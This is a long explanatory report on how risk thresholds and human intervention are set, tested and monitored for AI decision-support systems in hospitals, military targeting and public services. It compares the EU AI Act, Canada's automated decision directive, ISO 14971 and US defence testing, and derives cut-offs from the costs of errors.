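# Risk thresholds and human intervention in AI-enabled decision support: how thresholds are set, tested and checked against performance

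## What a risk threshold is and how it calls in a person

AI-enabled decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to give a person a score, warning or recommendation, and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use it to spot patients who are getting worse, armed forces use it to identify possible targets, and banks and public agencies use it to find suspicious transactions. No organisation has enough staff to examine every output closely, so organisations set risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of risk or performance, fixed in advance, at which a person must take a specified action. For example, a nurse may have to read the patient's chart, or an officer may have to send a proposed target up the chain of command.

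By definition, an AI-enabled decision support system leaves the decision to a person. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the work of such software into indicating information, predicting events and recommending actions. The user interprets the output and decides whether to act on it. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it will attack the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

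The best-known American military example is the Maven Smart System, which helps select targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in 2022 a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. It also quotes US Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. A medical example is the Advance Alert Monitor, which looks for patients whose condition may soon decline. Kaiser Permanente's *Real Time In Hospital Alerts* reports that the system runs in all 21 of the company's hospitals in Northern California. In public services, a benefits office might score claims for likely fraud and leave a caseworker to decide whether to stop a payment.

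A system can count as decision support in one mode but not in another. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system does so without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun use this example to argue that whether a system is decision support depends as much on its configuration and rules of engagement as on its technology. The US Navy's Close-in Weapons System can also fire by itself, but crews enable that setting only under strict conditions and by a set protocol. *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends similar risk-based rules for decision support.

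### Four kinds of threshold

People use the word "threshold" for four different things, which belong to different stages of a system's lifecycle, from the decisions before development to the system's review or retirement.

A tier boundary sorts whole uses of a system into risk levels and fixes how much human involvement each level needs, with more serious risks requiring more. It should be set before development begins. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers at the University of Southern Denmark compiled with 49 practitioners and scholars, divides the life of a military system into nine stages. It places this choice in the first stage, where it falls mainly to political and strategic decision-makers. The EU AI Act also sorts civilian uses by risk. Because a tier boundary does not distinguish between individual cases,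 a tool that nominates targets stays in the same tier even when little is happening.

Testing has its own threshold, called the acceptance threshold, which is the performance a system must show before anyone may use it. A hospital might require a warning score to catch at least 80% of deteriorating patients in the hospital's own past records. The AutoPractices Project recommends that testers compare performance with the thresholds set earlier and try out the human steps, both in the conditions the planners foresaw and in edge cases, which are rare or unforeseen conditions at the limits of the design. If the system falls short, one option is not to deploy it.

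Once the system is running, a routing threshold decides whether each case goes to a person or to a more thorough check. It may do this thousands of times a day. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a version with two cut-offs. The system rejects every case that scores below the lower cut-off, accepts every case above the upper one, and sends those in between to a human reviewer. Strictly, this is decision support only within that band, because no person reviews the cases outside it. By contrast, a hospital patient who scores below the cut-off for an alert still gets ordinary care, and a nurse may notice the problem anyway.

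A monitoring limit is the level of overall performance after release at which the organisation must review, restrict or stop the software. If the hospital's limit is 70% and the score caught only 65% of deteriorating patients last quarter, someone must review, restrict or stop the score, regardless of any one patient's condition. CSET similarly advises commanders to make every deployment reversible, set criteria for continuing it, and adjust or end it when conditions on the ground change in ways that would affect performance.

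### Where the numbers should come from

All four thresholds should follow from a stated risk tolerance, which is the amount and kind of harm that those responsible have decided to accept. Data can show how often a score misses a sick patient at a given cut-off, but those responsible have to decide how many misses are too many.

Suppose a hospital board decides that its warning score may miss at most one deteriorating patient in five. Because a missed patient could die, the board places this use in a tier where a nurse must review every alert and a doctor keeps the decision about intensive care. The acceptance threshold is a catch rate of at least 80% in testing. The routing threshold is the cut-off that achieves that rate on local patients. The monitoring limit is 80% or slightly lower, to allow for chance variation in a single month's cases. If the board later tolerates only one miss in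 ten, all three values must change, and nurses will get more alerts.

Different people set the numbers at different times. A vendor may ship the software with a default cut-off, a regulator may define the tiers, and a quality department may choose the monitoring limit years later. The results might not agree with each other, and any of them might not reflect a decision about harm. In war, conditions and risk tolerance also change from one operation to the next, which is why CSET wants commanders to prepare their forces to adapt software settings accordingly.

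### What the person can do

Crossing a threshold has no effect unless it triggers an intervention mechanism, which consists of a procedure and the technical means to carry it out. Six such mechanisms are common, and each fails in a different way.

- Cross-check. The person compares the output with another source, such as the patient's chart or separate intelligence. This takes time, and it takes a source that does not rest on the same data as the output.
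- Second reader. Another qualified person judges the same case. The organisation needs a spare competent reader, who should see the evidence and not only the first reader's conclusion.
- Referral to a higher authority. The case goes to someone with wider powers. That person must be reachable before the decision falls due, and must receive enough information to do more than sign.
- Enforced delay. A rule or the software itself holds back action for a while. It helps only where the situation can wait and where the person has something useful to find out in the meantime.
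- Override. The person decides against the output. This takes the competence to recognise an error and the authority to act on that judgement, without having to fear the consequences of disagreeing with the machine.
- Switch-off. Someone stops the system. Authority matters most here, along with a control that works and some other way of doing the job afterwards.

Time, information, competence and authority recur throughout the list in different combinations. The AutoPractices Project includes nearly the same requirements in its definition of human agency, which is the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do in context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. A reviewer who lacks any one of these can still click "approve", and the human step will be recorded as complete.

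Kaiser's system shows how an organisation can supply all four. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*, an account of the roll-out, explains that managers took the score off bedside staff's dashboards and put a remote nurse between the software and the hospital's rapid response team. The remote nurse reviews the chart and, where necessary, contacts the response-team nurse, who settles the next steps with the bedside team. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, describes the same chain. Passing an alert through three sets of people is feasible because the software aims to give about 12 hours' warning.

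Other scores give staff less time to respond. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores using patient records from seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. At their chosen high-risk cut-off, the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely available commercial score, gave a median warning of one hour before the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care. Relaying an alert through three nurses would take much of that hour.

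In targeting, time pressure comes partly from the software's main selling point, which is speed. Admiral Cooper also claims that AI tools can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI can save similar amounts of time in ammunition supply and air sortie planning without loss of human judgement, though they expect new risks. CSET is more wary, warning that assumptions about speed and staffing can lead to hasty or under-resourced decisions. Much depends on whether a force gives the hours it saves to the people who check the outputs or uses them to handle more targets with fewer people. The second choice leaves reviewers less protected against automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of an alert, when other information shows the system is wrong.

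### One score, two cut-offs

In this example, a hospital has 10,000 patients, of whom 500 will deteriorate. A warning score ranks them by risk, and the hospital must choose the score at which a nurse gets an alert. Cut-off A is lower and more cautious than cut-off B. For simplicity, each patient triggers at most one alert.

| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,350 | 585 |
| True alerts (the patient deteriorates) | 400 | 300 |
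| False alerts | 950 | 285 |
| Deteriorating patients without an alert | 100 | 200 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Share of alerts that are true | 30% | 51% |

Sensitivity is the share of true problems that the system flags, which is 400 of 500 at cut-off A. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, here 8,550 of the 9,500 patients who stay stable, or 90%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of alerts the nurse receives that are true. At cut-off A, about seven in ten alerts are for patients who were not going to deteriorate, despite the 90% specificity, because stable patients so outnumber the others that a small error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

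For the same reason, the share of true alerts depends on how common the problem is. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (2026), a guide for clinicians, makes this point about predictive values in general. Suppose the hospital moves the score to a healthier ward, where only 100 patients in 10,000 will deteriorate, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Cut-off A now produces 80 true alerts and 990 false ones. The total number of alerts falls by about a fifth, but the share that are true drops from 30% to 7.5%.

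Moving the routing threshold from A to B gives the nurses 765 fewer alerts, which saves 255 hours of work if each alert takes 20 minutes. However, 100 more patients deteriorate without a warning. Changing the threshold on this score cannot reduce both misses and false alerts, because raising it can only remove alerts and lowering it can only add them. Choosing between A and B therefore means putting some value on a missed patient and on an hour of a nurse's time, and a formula that weights the two can make those values explicit.

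Real hospitals face the same trade-off. Of the 362,926 hospital stays that Edelson and colleagues examined, 4.6% ended in deterioration, close to the 5% in the example. One of the scores, a machine-learning model called eCART, would have set off alerts in 73,761 stays at a cut-off of 94 and in 46,682 at a cut-off of 97, leaving staff about 27,000 fewer patients to check. But the higher cut-off would also have caught 12,711 deteriorating patients instead of 13,989, missing 1,278 more. The median warning time, which the 10,000-patient example leaves out, would have fallen from 22 hours to 11. These figures come from past records, so they show what the alerts would have flagged, not what nurses would have done about them.

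Sensitivity also depends on what is counted. Edelson and colleagues report a sensitivity of 84% for eCART at the cut-off of 94 when they count hospital stays, because one alert at any time before the event is enough. The sensitivity is 52% when they count single readings of the score and check whether each reading in the 24 hours before an event was above the cut-off. Both figures are correct, so an acceptance threshold of "80% sensitivity" is incomplete unless it specifies the unit of counting.

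Organisations often choose a cut-off according to how many alarms their staff can handle, before anyone has discussed harm. In *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a score from 0 to 100 at a Korean hospital. Several of them work for the company behind the score. A standard statistical rule, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, gave a cut-off of 15, with a sensitivity of 78% and 19.2 alarms per 100 patient-days. Another common rule, which balances sensitivity against the share of alerts that are true, gave a cut-off of 60, with 0.7 alarms per 100 patient-days but a sensitivity of only 19%. The researchers instead chose 29, to keep alarms within a range they considered manageable, 3 to 10 per 100 patient-days. At that cut-off, sensitivity was 59%. This is a reasonable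 way to protect nurses from alarms they would end up ignoring, but a hospital that adopts it also accepts a miss rate of about 41%, even if no one there has decided that this rate is tolerable.

None of these measures shows calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated score gives 200 patients a 20% risk, about 40 of them will deteriorate. If every stated risk were twice the true one, the score would still rank patients in the same order, and a hospital that doubled its cut-off would flag the same people, with the same sensitivity and specificity. But a hospital that wants a nurse to visit every patient with a 10% risk, and takes the score at face value by setting the cut-off at 10%, will send nurses to patients whose real risk is 5%. The consequences can be worse in surgery. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026), a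 review of AI in gynaecological cancer, warns that a model that overestimates the spread of a tumour can lead surgeons to remove lymph nodes needlessly.

### What the evidence has to answer

A threshold can be badly wrong without anyone noticing, since a system that rarely raises an alert causes few complaints. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports such a case in the bedside warning system it presents, which had used an arbitrary fixed cut-off of 0.72. In a test on 160,748 stretches of patient data, only 621 scored high enough for an alert, and the system caught 13% of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated. Deriving the cut-off from the model's scores gave 0.153.

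The calculations above count a true alert as a patient caught, which assumes that the nurse comes, understands the problem and does the right thing. Muric and Minton state this assumption explicitly. Their model treats the human reviewer as perfect, so every case in the review band ends in a correct decision, and widening the band can only reduce errors. Real reviewers tire and may defer to the score, so a wider band could make each review worse.

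A threshold suits a particular model, population and way of recording data. If any of these changes, the system may no longer perform as it did when the threshold was set. Researchers call the difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from 2020, when models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail as the pandemic changed people's habits. Operators can sometimes, but not always, see such a decline for themselves.

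## What written frameworks require

Governments, standards bodies and research groups have written rules on how to set thresholds and what people should do when a system crosses one. These documents are good evidence of what an organisation has promised or what a regulator could hold it to, but not of results. For example, a hospital can follow every clause of a human oversight rule while its nurses still miss the same patients as its software.

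### Nine stages in the life of a military system

The AutoPractices toolkit takes its nine stages from *A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle*, a white paper by the standards association of the IEEE, an international body of engineers. The paper covers autonomous and intelligent systems in defence. It offers a way to identify the technical points on which legal compliance depends and determine who is responsible and accountable at each point in a system's life. The stages run from before development through research, procurement, testing, training, strategic decisions, operational command and tactical use to review or retirement. They can overlap, and a system already in use may return to testing after an update.

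The AutoPractices Project recommends that the political and strategic decision-makers who set the tier boundaries before development also design a risk assessment framework at that stage. They can add instructions for each level of risk to the armed forces' existing rules of engagement, targeting doctrines and planning tools. The framework should also take account of the type of conflict. The toolkit treats accepting risk as a political choice, which seems right, since engineers have no mandate to make it.

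The same decision-makers classify the system's role in the use of force. Software that finds patterns in surveillance data has a different role from software that recommends a strike, though an error in either can spread down the chain of command. The decision-makers then design intervention mechanisms to suit that role. In the toolkit's words, "a higher risk threshold demands a higher level of human intervention". A higher threshold here means a more serious level of risk, and so a higher tier, rather than a greater tolerance of harm. A force might let one analyst spot-check a tool that summarises reports, but require two officers and a commander to review every output of a tool that nominates targets.

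Another first-stage recommendation is that planners consider how long a system may stay in use before someone reviews, updates or retests it, which amounts to a time-based monitoring limit. Checks at fixed intervals can catch a slow decline that no single user would notice.

Developers and procurement officials have to make sure the product reflects these choices. The project recommends that developers build in ways for people to step in and design screens that show which data points led the software to a target. The screens should preferably offer several courses of action, because nudging the user towards one leaves less room to deliberate. Procurement officials should check the vendor's product against the thresholds and ask future users how much intervention they need. The project acknowledges that many armed forces buy finished products, which makes it hard to involve users early.

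At the testing stage, the project calls for trials of the intervention mechanisms in foreseen conditions and edge cases, along with several further checks. Testers should use precise measures, because the project's participants feared that staff would complete legal and ethical checklists merely to get a system delivered. Governments should use independent audits and run their own tests, even when a vendor or ally supplies results. Testers should also check whether users have the information and authority to make lawful decisions. For example, a tool may identify vehicles very accurately but give its user no way to judge whether attacking one would be legal.

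Once the system is in use, operators apply the intervention mechanisms and keep records of the targeting process. These records should be fuller for higher-risk systems. The project also suggests recorders like the black boxes in aircraft. Afterwards, a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts compares the outcomes with the original risk framework. The panel documents whether the force can keep using the system or should update, pause or discontinue it, and can also revise the framework.

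The project's recommendations give no error rate, review interval or minimum time for a human check, so each armed force has to set its own. Without these figures, a review panel has little basis for the final comparison. It can check 14 wrong identifications against a limit of 10, but hardly against a commitment to keep mistakes low. Some forces have fixed numerical cut-offs for expected civilian casualties, but those limit the harm from an attack, not the software's error rate.

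The toolkit is best read as informed opinion. The researchers gathered views through surveys, interviews and workshops, and the participants reviewed the drafts. The project did not test whether forces that follow the advice make fewer mistakes. The advice is voluntary, and the researchers distinguish it from states' duties under international humanitarian law. Its strongest point is that early choices by a system's designers and buyers limit what people can do later, so a commander may have less control over the system than she believes.

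### Thresholds and objectives in US defence testing

Requirements documents for major American defence procurement programmes have long set two numerical values for key performance measures. The threshold is the minimum acceptable value, below which the system's usefulness becomes doubtful. The objective is the value the buyer would like to reach, beyond which further improvement is not worth the money. The programme's test plan, usually called a Test and Evaluation Master Plan, sets out which tests will produce the data used to judge performance on each measure.

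Suppose a tool for recognising vehicles has a threshold of 85% correct identifications and an objective of 95%. If it scores 90%, it passes, and officials can decide whether closing the five-point gap to the objective justifies more spending. If it scores 80%, it fails, and officials have to choose between repairing the tool, restricting its use, lowering the requirement and cancelling the programme. The 85% is a threshold for accepting the tool, so an operator cannot use it to judge a single doubtful output.

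US law defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of equipment for use in combat by typical military users. A plan can therefore apply the percentage to the whole team, counting an identification as correct only if the operator ends up with the right answer, or to the software alone. The team's score can be higher or lower than the software's. Suppose the software is right in 90 cases out of 100. If the operators correct five of its ten errors but replace ten of its correct answers with wrong ones, the team is right in only 85 cases.

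Under US law, test plans for major programmes also need approval from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official who reports to Congress and works outside the offices that buy weapons. Neither the AutoPractices toolkit nor most civilian rules give a named official this role.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian systems, the Act itself sets the risk tiers. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as law enforcement, education, border control and access to public benefits. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. A tool that decides who is eligible for benefits would be high-risk under Annex III, and a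 hospital's warning score would probably be high-risk under Annex I, as a medical device. Annex III includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the Act's strictest duties do not apply to much of the software banks use to look for suspicious transactions.

Keeping a person in charge of the decision does not take a system out of the high-risk tier. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines from 2026, explains that human involvement does not change a system's purpose or area of use, and that human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. For some decision support, the provider, meaning the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, may argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, for example if it only prepares material for an assessment. The provider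 must document that argument before release, and national authorities can ask to see it.

Article 9 contains the Act's main rule on thresholds. It requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to reduce them until what remains is acceptable. Before release, the provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold, but the term most naturally means a stated level on a statistical measure, such as flagging at least 80% of the patients who deteriorate. The provider chooses both the measure and the level, but it must set the level before testing, so a provider whose system catches 74% of these patients cannot claim afterwards that its target was 70%.

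Article 15 adds that a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout its life. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that accuracy in machine learning means the share of all predictions that are correct. The Commission's request for standards defines it more broadly, as the system's ability to do the task its developers designed it for. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The declared figures hold only at a particular cut-off, so a hospital that raises the cut-off to reduce alerts for its nurses may get a lower sensitivity than the vendor declared.

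Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them to a degree that fits the risk. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can lift this rule for police, border and asylum work. For other systems, the Act does not specify how many people must review an output or how long they must have to do so.

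Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. A hospital or benefits office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. This duty works as a monitoring limit, but the Act doesn't give a number for it, so one hospital may suspend a risk score after a month of poor results and another only after a patient has died.

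Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting performance data as long as the system is in use and checking whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Commission was originally going to impose a common template for these plans. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that companies can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility may make products harder to compare. Two vendors of similar warning scores could track different measures, and a hospital would struggle to tell which product had declined more.

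### How an assessor would check

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the legal duties into activities that an assessor can carry out. It divides these into controls, which examine procedures, documents and safeguards, and tests, which measure how a system behaves. For robustness and accuracy, it lists mostly tests: stress tests with extreme loads or edge cases, checks for changes in the incoming data, fault injection, simulated attacks and a review of calibration.

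For human agency and oversight, by contrast, all seven methods that Buscemi and colleagues list are controls. An assessor confirms that an operator can take over at any time, that people can supervise the system and that tamper-evident logs exist. The transfer of control to a person after a failure, which they list under robustness, is also a control. An assessor who used only these methods could approve a warning score with a working override button without learning whether nurses press it at the right moments. The AutoPractices Project goes further and would have testers exercise the mechanisms and observe how the interface affects users' decisions. Measuring whether oversight is effective takes experiments on people. Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive.

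### Standards and dates

The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal duty. Providers may also show compliance in other ways.

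The first such standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on a Spanish engineering site, the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A company can therefore show that it has orderly procedures for testing, but it has no equivalent route yet for showing that it tested against a sensible threshold.

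The standards closest to that question are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members for comment in May 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists both it and the planned standard on human oversight as under development. To save time, CEN and CENELEC now allow a draft to skip the final formal vote if the consultation on it, called the enquiry, goes well, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version, so if an expert objects to how a draft handles thresholds, it might be published first and revised later.

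These delays are one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The 2026 amendment also cites the slow creation of national authorities and the extra cost to companies. The rules for Annex III uses, originally due on 2 August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Articles 9, 14, 15 and 26 keep their wording but apply from the new dates. Article 72 is outside the postponed chapter, but its duties apply to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems apply only from the new dates.

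The European Union applies the duties to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit was sold before that date, later unchanged units of the same model are also exempt, so a vendor could keep selling an unchanged warning score after August 2028 without ever setting a threshold under Article 9. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. Until the duties begin, there can be no enforcement record for judging whether they work.

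### Canada fixes the human role by impact level

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the consequences of the decision. The total score places the system at one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum.

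At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision. The 50% boundary between levels II and III therefore separates automated decisions from decision support. Higher levels also require outside peer review and more senior approval, which at level IV must come from the Treasury Board itself.

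Safeguards can move a system across that boundary. If a department's answers on consultation, data quality and similar precautions earn at least 80% of the available points, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. A raw score of 58% then falls to about 49%, which moves the system from level III to level II, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. The deduction makes some sense because precautions reduce risk, but they are not an obvious substitute for a caseworker who can spot an error in a particular applicant's file.

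The Canadian questionnaire also includes a question about whether the system will assist a human decision-maker or replace one, so the planned human role affects the score. In the EU, that role does not affect the classification. The Canadian approach has the advantage of a clear trigger, because an official can tell from the score whether a person must decide. But the trigger is based on impact rather than performance. The directive requires testing and monitoring but sets no minimum accuracy, and two systems at level III can have very different error rates.

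### Medical devices: the maker decides what is acceptable

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. It defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of a harm and its severity. The company's top management sets a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the plan for each device includes criteria based on that policy. A maker of warning scores might accept a treatment delay that causes brief discomfort in one in a thousand patients, but accept a delay that could contribute to a death only at a far lower rate.

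If a risk exceeds the criteria, the company must first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings, instructions or training. An instruction to check the patient's chart before trusting a low score belongs to the last group. This ranking is poorly suited to decision support, where the whole safety case may rest on a person checking the output. If the company cannot practicably reduce the risk further, it may still release the device, provided the medical benefits outweigh the remaining risk. After release, it must collect information from use and reopen the assessment if a risk proves unacceptable.

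Criteria of this kind assume a particular setting. A manufacturer may judge it acceptable for its score to miss 40% of deteriorating patients because nurses still make their usual rounds. The same miss rate is far more dangerous in a hospital that cuts the rounds because it has bought the score. The manufacturer and the hospital can therefore tolerate different levels of risk while both comply with the standard.

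European makers of medical AI will have to satisfy both device law and the AI Act. The Act lets them add AI-specific risks to their existing risk management systems. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law protects people at least as well as particular duties in the Act. The Commission may limit those duties, including those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy, for products covered by such law, as long as overall protection does not fall.

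### Who should decide what is accurate enough

The EU Act, the Canadian directive and ISO 14971 do not set a minimum accuracy for decision support. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that general standards are unlikely to set one either, because choosing an acceptance threshold involves judging how much harm is tolerable. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in pictures of moles. One such app advertised an accuracy of 99.8%. If two moles in a thousand are melanomas, an app that labels every mole harmless would also be 99.8% accurate, but would miss every melanoma.

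In their account, developers make judgements well before anyone picks the threshold. A developer first chooses a measure. Plain accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless referral as equally bad. Weighting the missed cancer more heavily means deciding how much clinic time is equivalent to a death, which some ethicists reject altogether. The developer then decides how to balance several measures. Combining them into a single score is convenient but makes it harder for an outsider to see which errors the developer cared about. The developer also chooses the test patients, and a test set can have the right proportions of women and of Black patients but still contain very few Black women, so that poor performance for them goes unnoticed.

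The acceptance threshold comes only after that. Comparing the software with a doctor still requires judgment, because someone must decide whether to use an average dermatologist or the best one, and whether the measured result or the lower end of its margin of error has to meet the threshold. The threshold should also depend on the software's role. If the software replaces a yearly check by a dermatologist, it should do better than dermatologists do. If it only gives family doctors an extra opinion on patients whom no specialist would otherwise see, a lower level of performance may be enough.

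The researchers conclude from this that uniform thresholds cannot work across all the uses the Act covers. They expect the standard on accuracy to regulate procedure, such as how to select and validate a measure, and to leave the value choices to providers and ultimately to the authorities that enforce the law. This argument is convincing for a law that covers both border control and skin cancer, but less so for a single, well-defined use. Public bodies often turn value judgements into numbers, as with speed limits and permitted levels of chemicals in drinking water, and a regulator could in principle set a minimum sensitivity for ward warning scores. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think even narrower standards are unlikely to set such a minimum, partly because experts do not agree on acceptable error rates.

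It is also unclear who would be entitled to make such a choice. Standards organisations are not elected, and outsiders have trouble following their work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up this complaint on 27 November 2026. The case for openness would be even stronger if a committee wrote a tolerable number of missed cancers into a standard.

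The main reply to the value-choice argument is that the law can be enforced without specifying a number. The Act's documentation rules require providers to list their measures, justify them for the specific system, and state the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. Market surveillance authorities, which check products after release, can act against a provider that fails to do this, and fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million. An authority can establish that a company never chose a sensitivity for its melanoma detector, or chose one after seeing the results, without knowing what the right sensitivity is.

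That reply works well against carelessness but less well against a poor choice that a company has documented thoroughly. Suppose a vendor writes ten pages of reasons for a sensitivity of 60%. The authority would have to show that 60% is not "appropriate", with no harmonised standard on accuracy to support it. Most providers also assess their own compliance, and outside reviewers may lack the access or resources to reconstruct the reasoning. Under the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies may provide the documentation in a simplified form, which could make the justification even less detailed. The duty still has some value, because it leaves a written number and a stated reason that a hospital, a court or a later review can compare with what happened.

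The table sets out who makes that choice under each framework and who looks at it afterwards.

| Framework | Who sets the threshold | Is a number required? | What people must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AutoPractices Project's toolkit (voluntary) | Political and strategic decision-makers, before development | No | Review, delay, override or switch off, with more intervention at higher risk | Testers and independent auditors, then a review panel after use |
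| US defence test plans | Officials who write the military requirements | Yes, a minimum and a goal for key measures | Decide whether to field, repair, restrict or cancel the system | Operational testers and, for major programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | Legislators set the tiers, and the provider sets the acceptance threshold | Yes in testing, but the provider chooses it | Oversee the system, override or stop it where necessary, and suspend use if a risk appears | Usually the provider itself, an outside body for some systems, and national authorities after release |
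| Canada's directive | The Treasury Board | Yes for the impact score, none for accuracy | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | The department itself, with outside peer review at higher levels |
| ISO 14971 | The manufacturer | No, criteria may be descriptive | Reduce the risk or show that benefits outweigh it, and reassess after release | The manufacturer, and regulators or outside assessors where device law requires it |

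## Deriving a threshold from the costs of error and of review

Most of these frameworks leave the threshold to whoever builds, buys or uses the system. Decision theory provides a way to calculate it from judgements of how bad it is to miss a true problem and how bad it is to raise a false alarm. Engineers and doctors have used versions of this calculation for about fifty years. When the cost of human review is included, the calculation also shows which cases are worth reviewing.

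### One cut-off and no reviewer

Suppose software estimates the probability p that a case is a true problem, and an organisation wants a rule for when to act on a case. Acting on a harmless case is a false positive, or false alarm, and costs C_FP. Ignoring a true problem is a false negative, or miss, and costs C_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing.

If the organisation acts, the case is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

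(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so they don't have to be expressed in money. Elkan (2001) derives the formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and notes that a cost can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness.

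One cut-off will not suit every case if the costs vary. In Elkan's illustration, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing an honest one. It earns 2% of the amount by approving an honest payment and loses the whole amount by approving a fraudulent one. On these figures, the bank should refuse a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40% for $10, 15% for $100 and 4% for $1,000.

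*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Experts often recommend a cut-off of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries whom the researchers consulted gave answers ranging from 5% (up to 19 needless operations per cancer) to 40% (up to 1.5).

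Van Calster and colleagues reject the rule of maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. With calibrated scores, this rule puts the cut-off at the prevalence, the share of patients who have the problem. It therefore treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm on a ward where 5% of patients deteriorate, and 99 times as bad on a ward where 1% do, although a death matters just as much on either ward.

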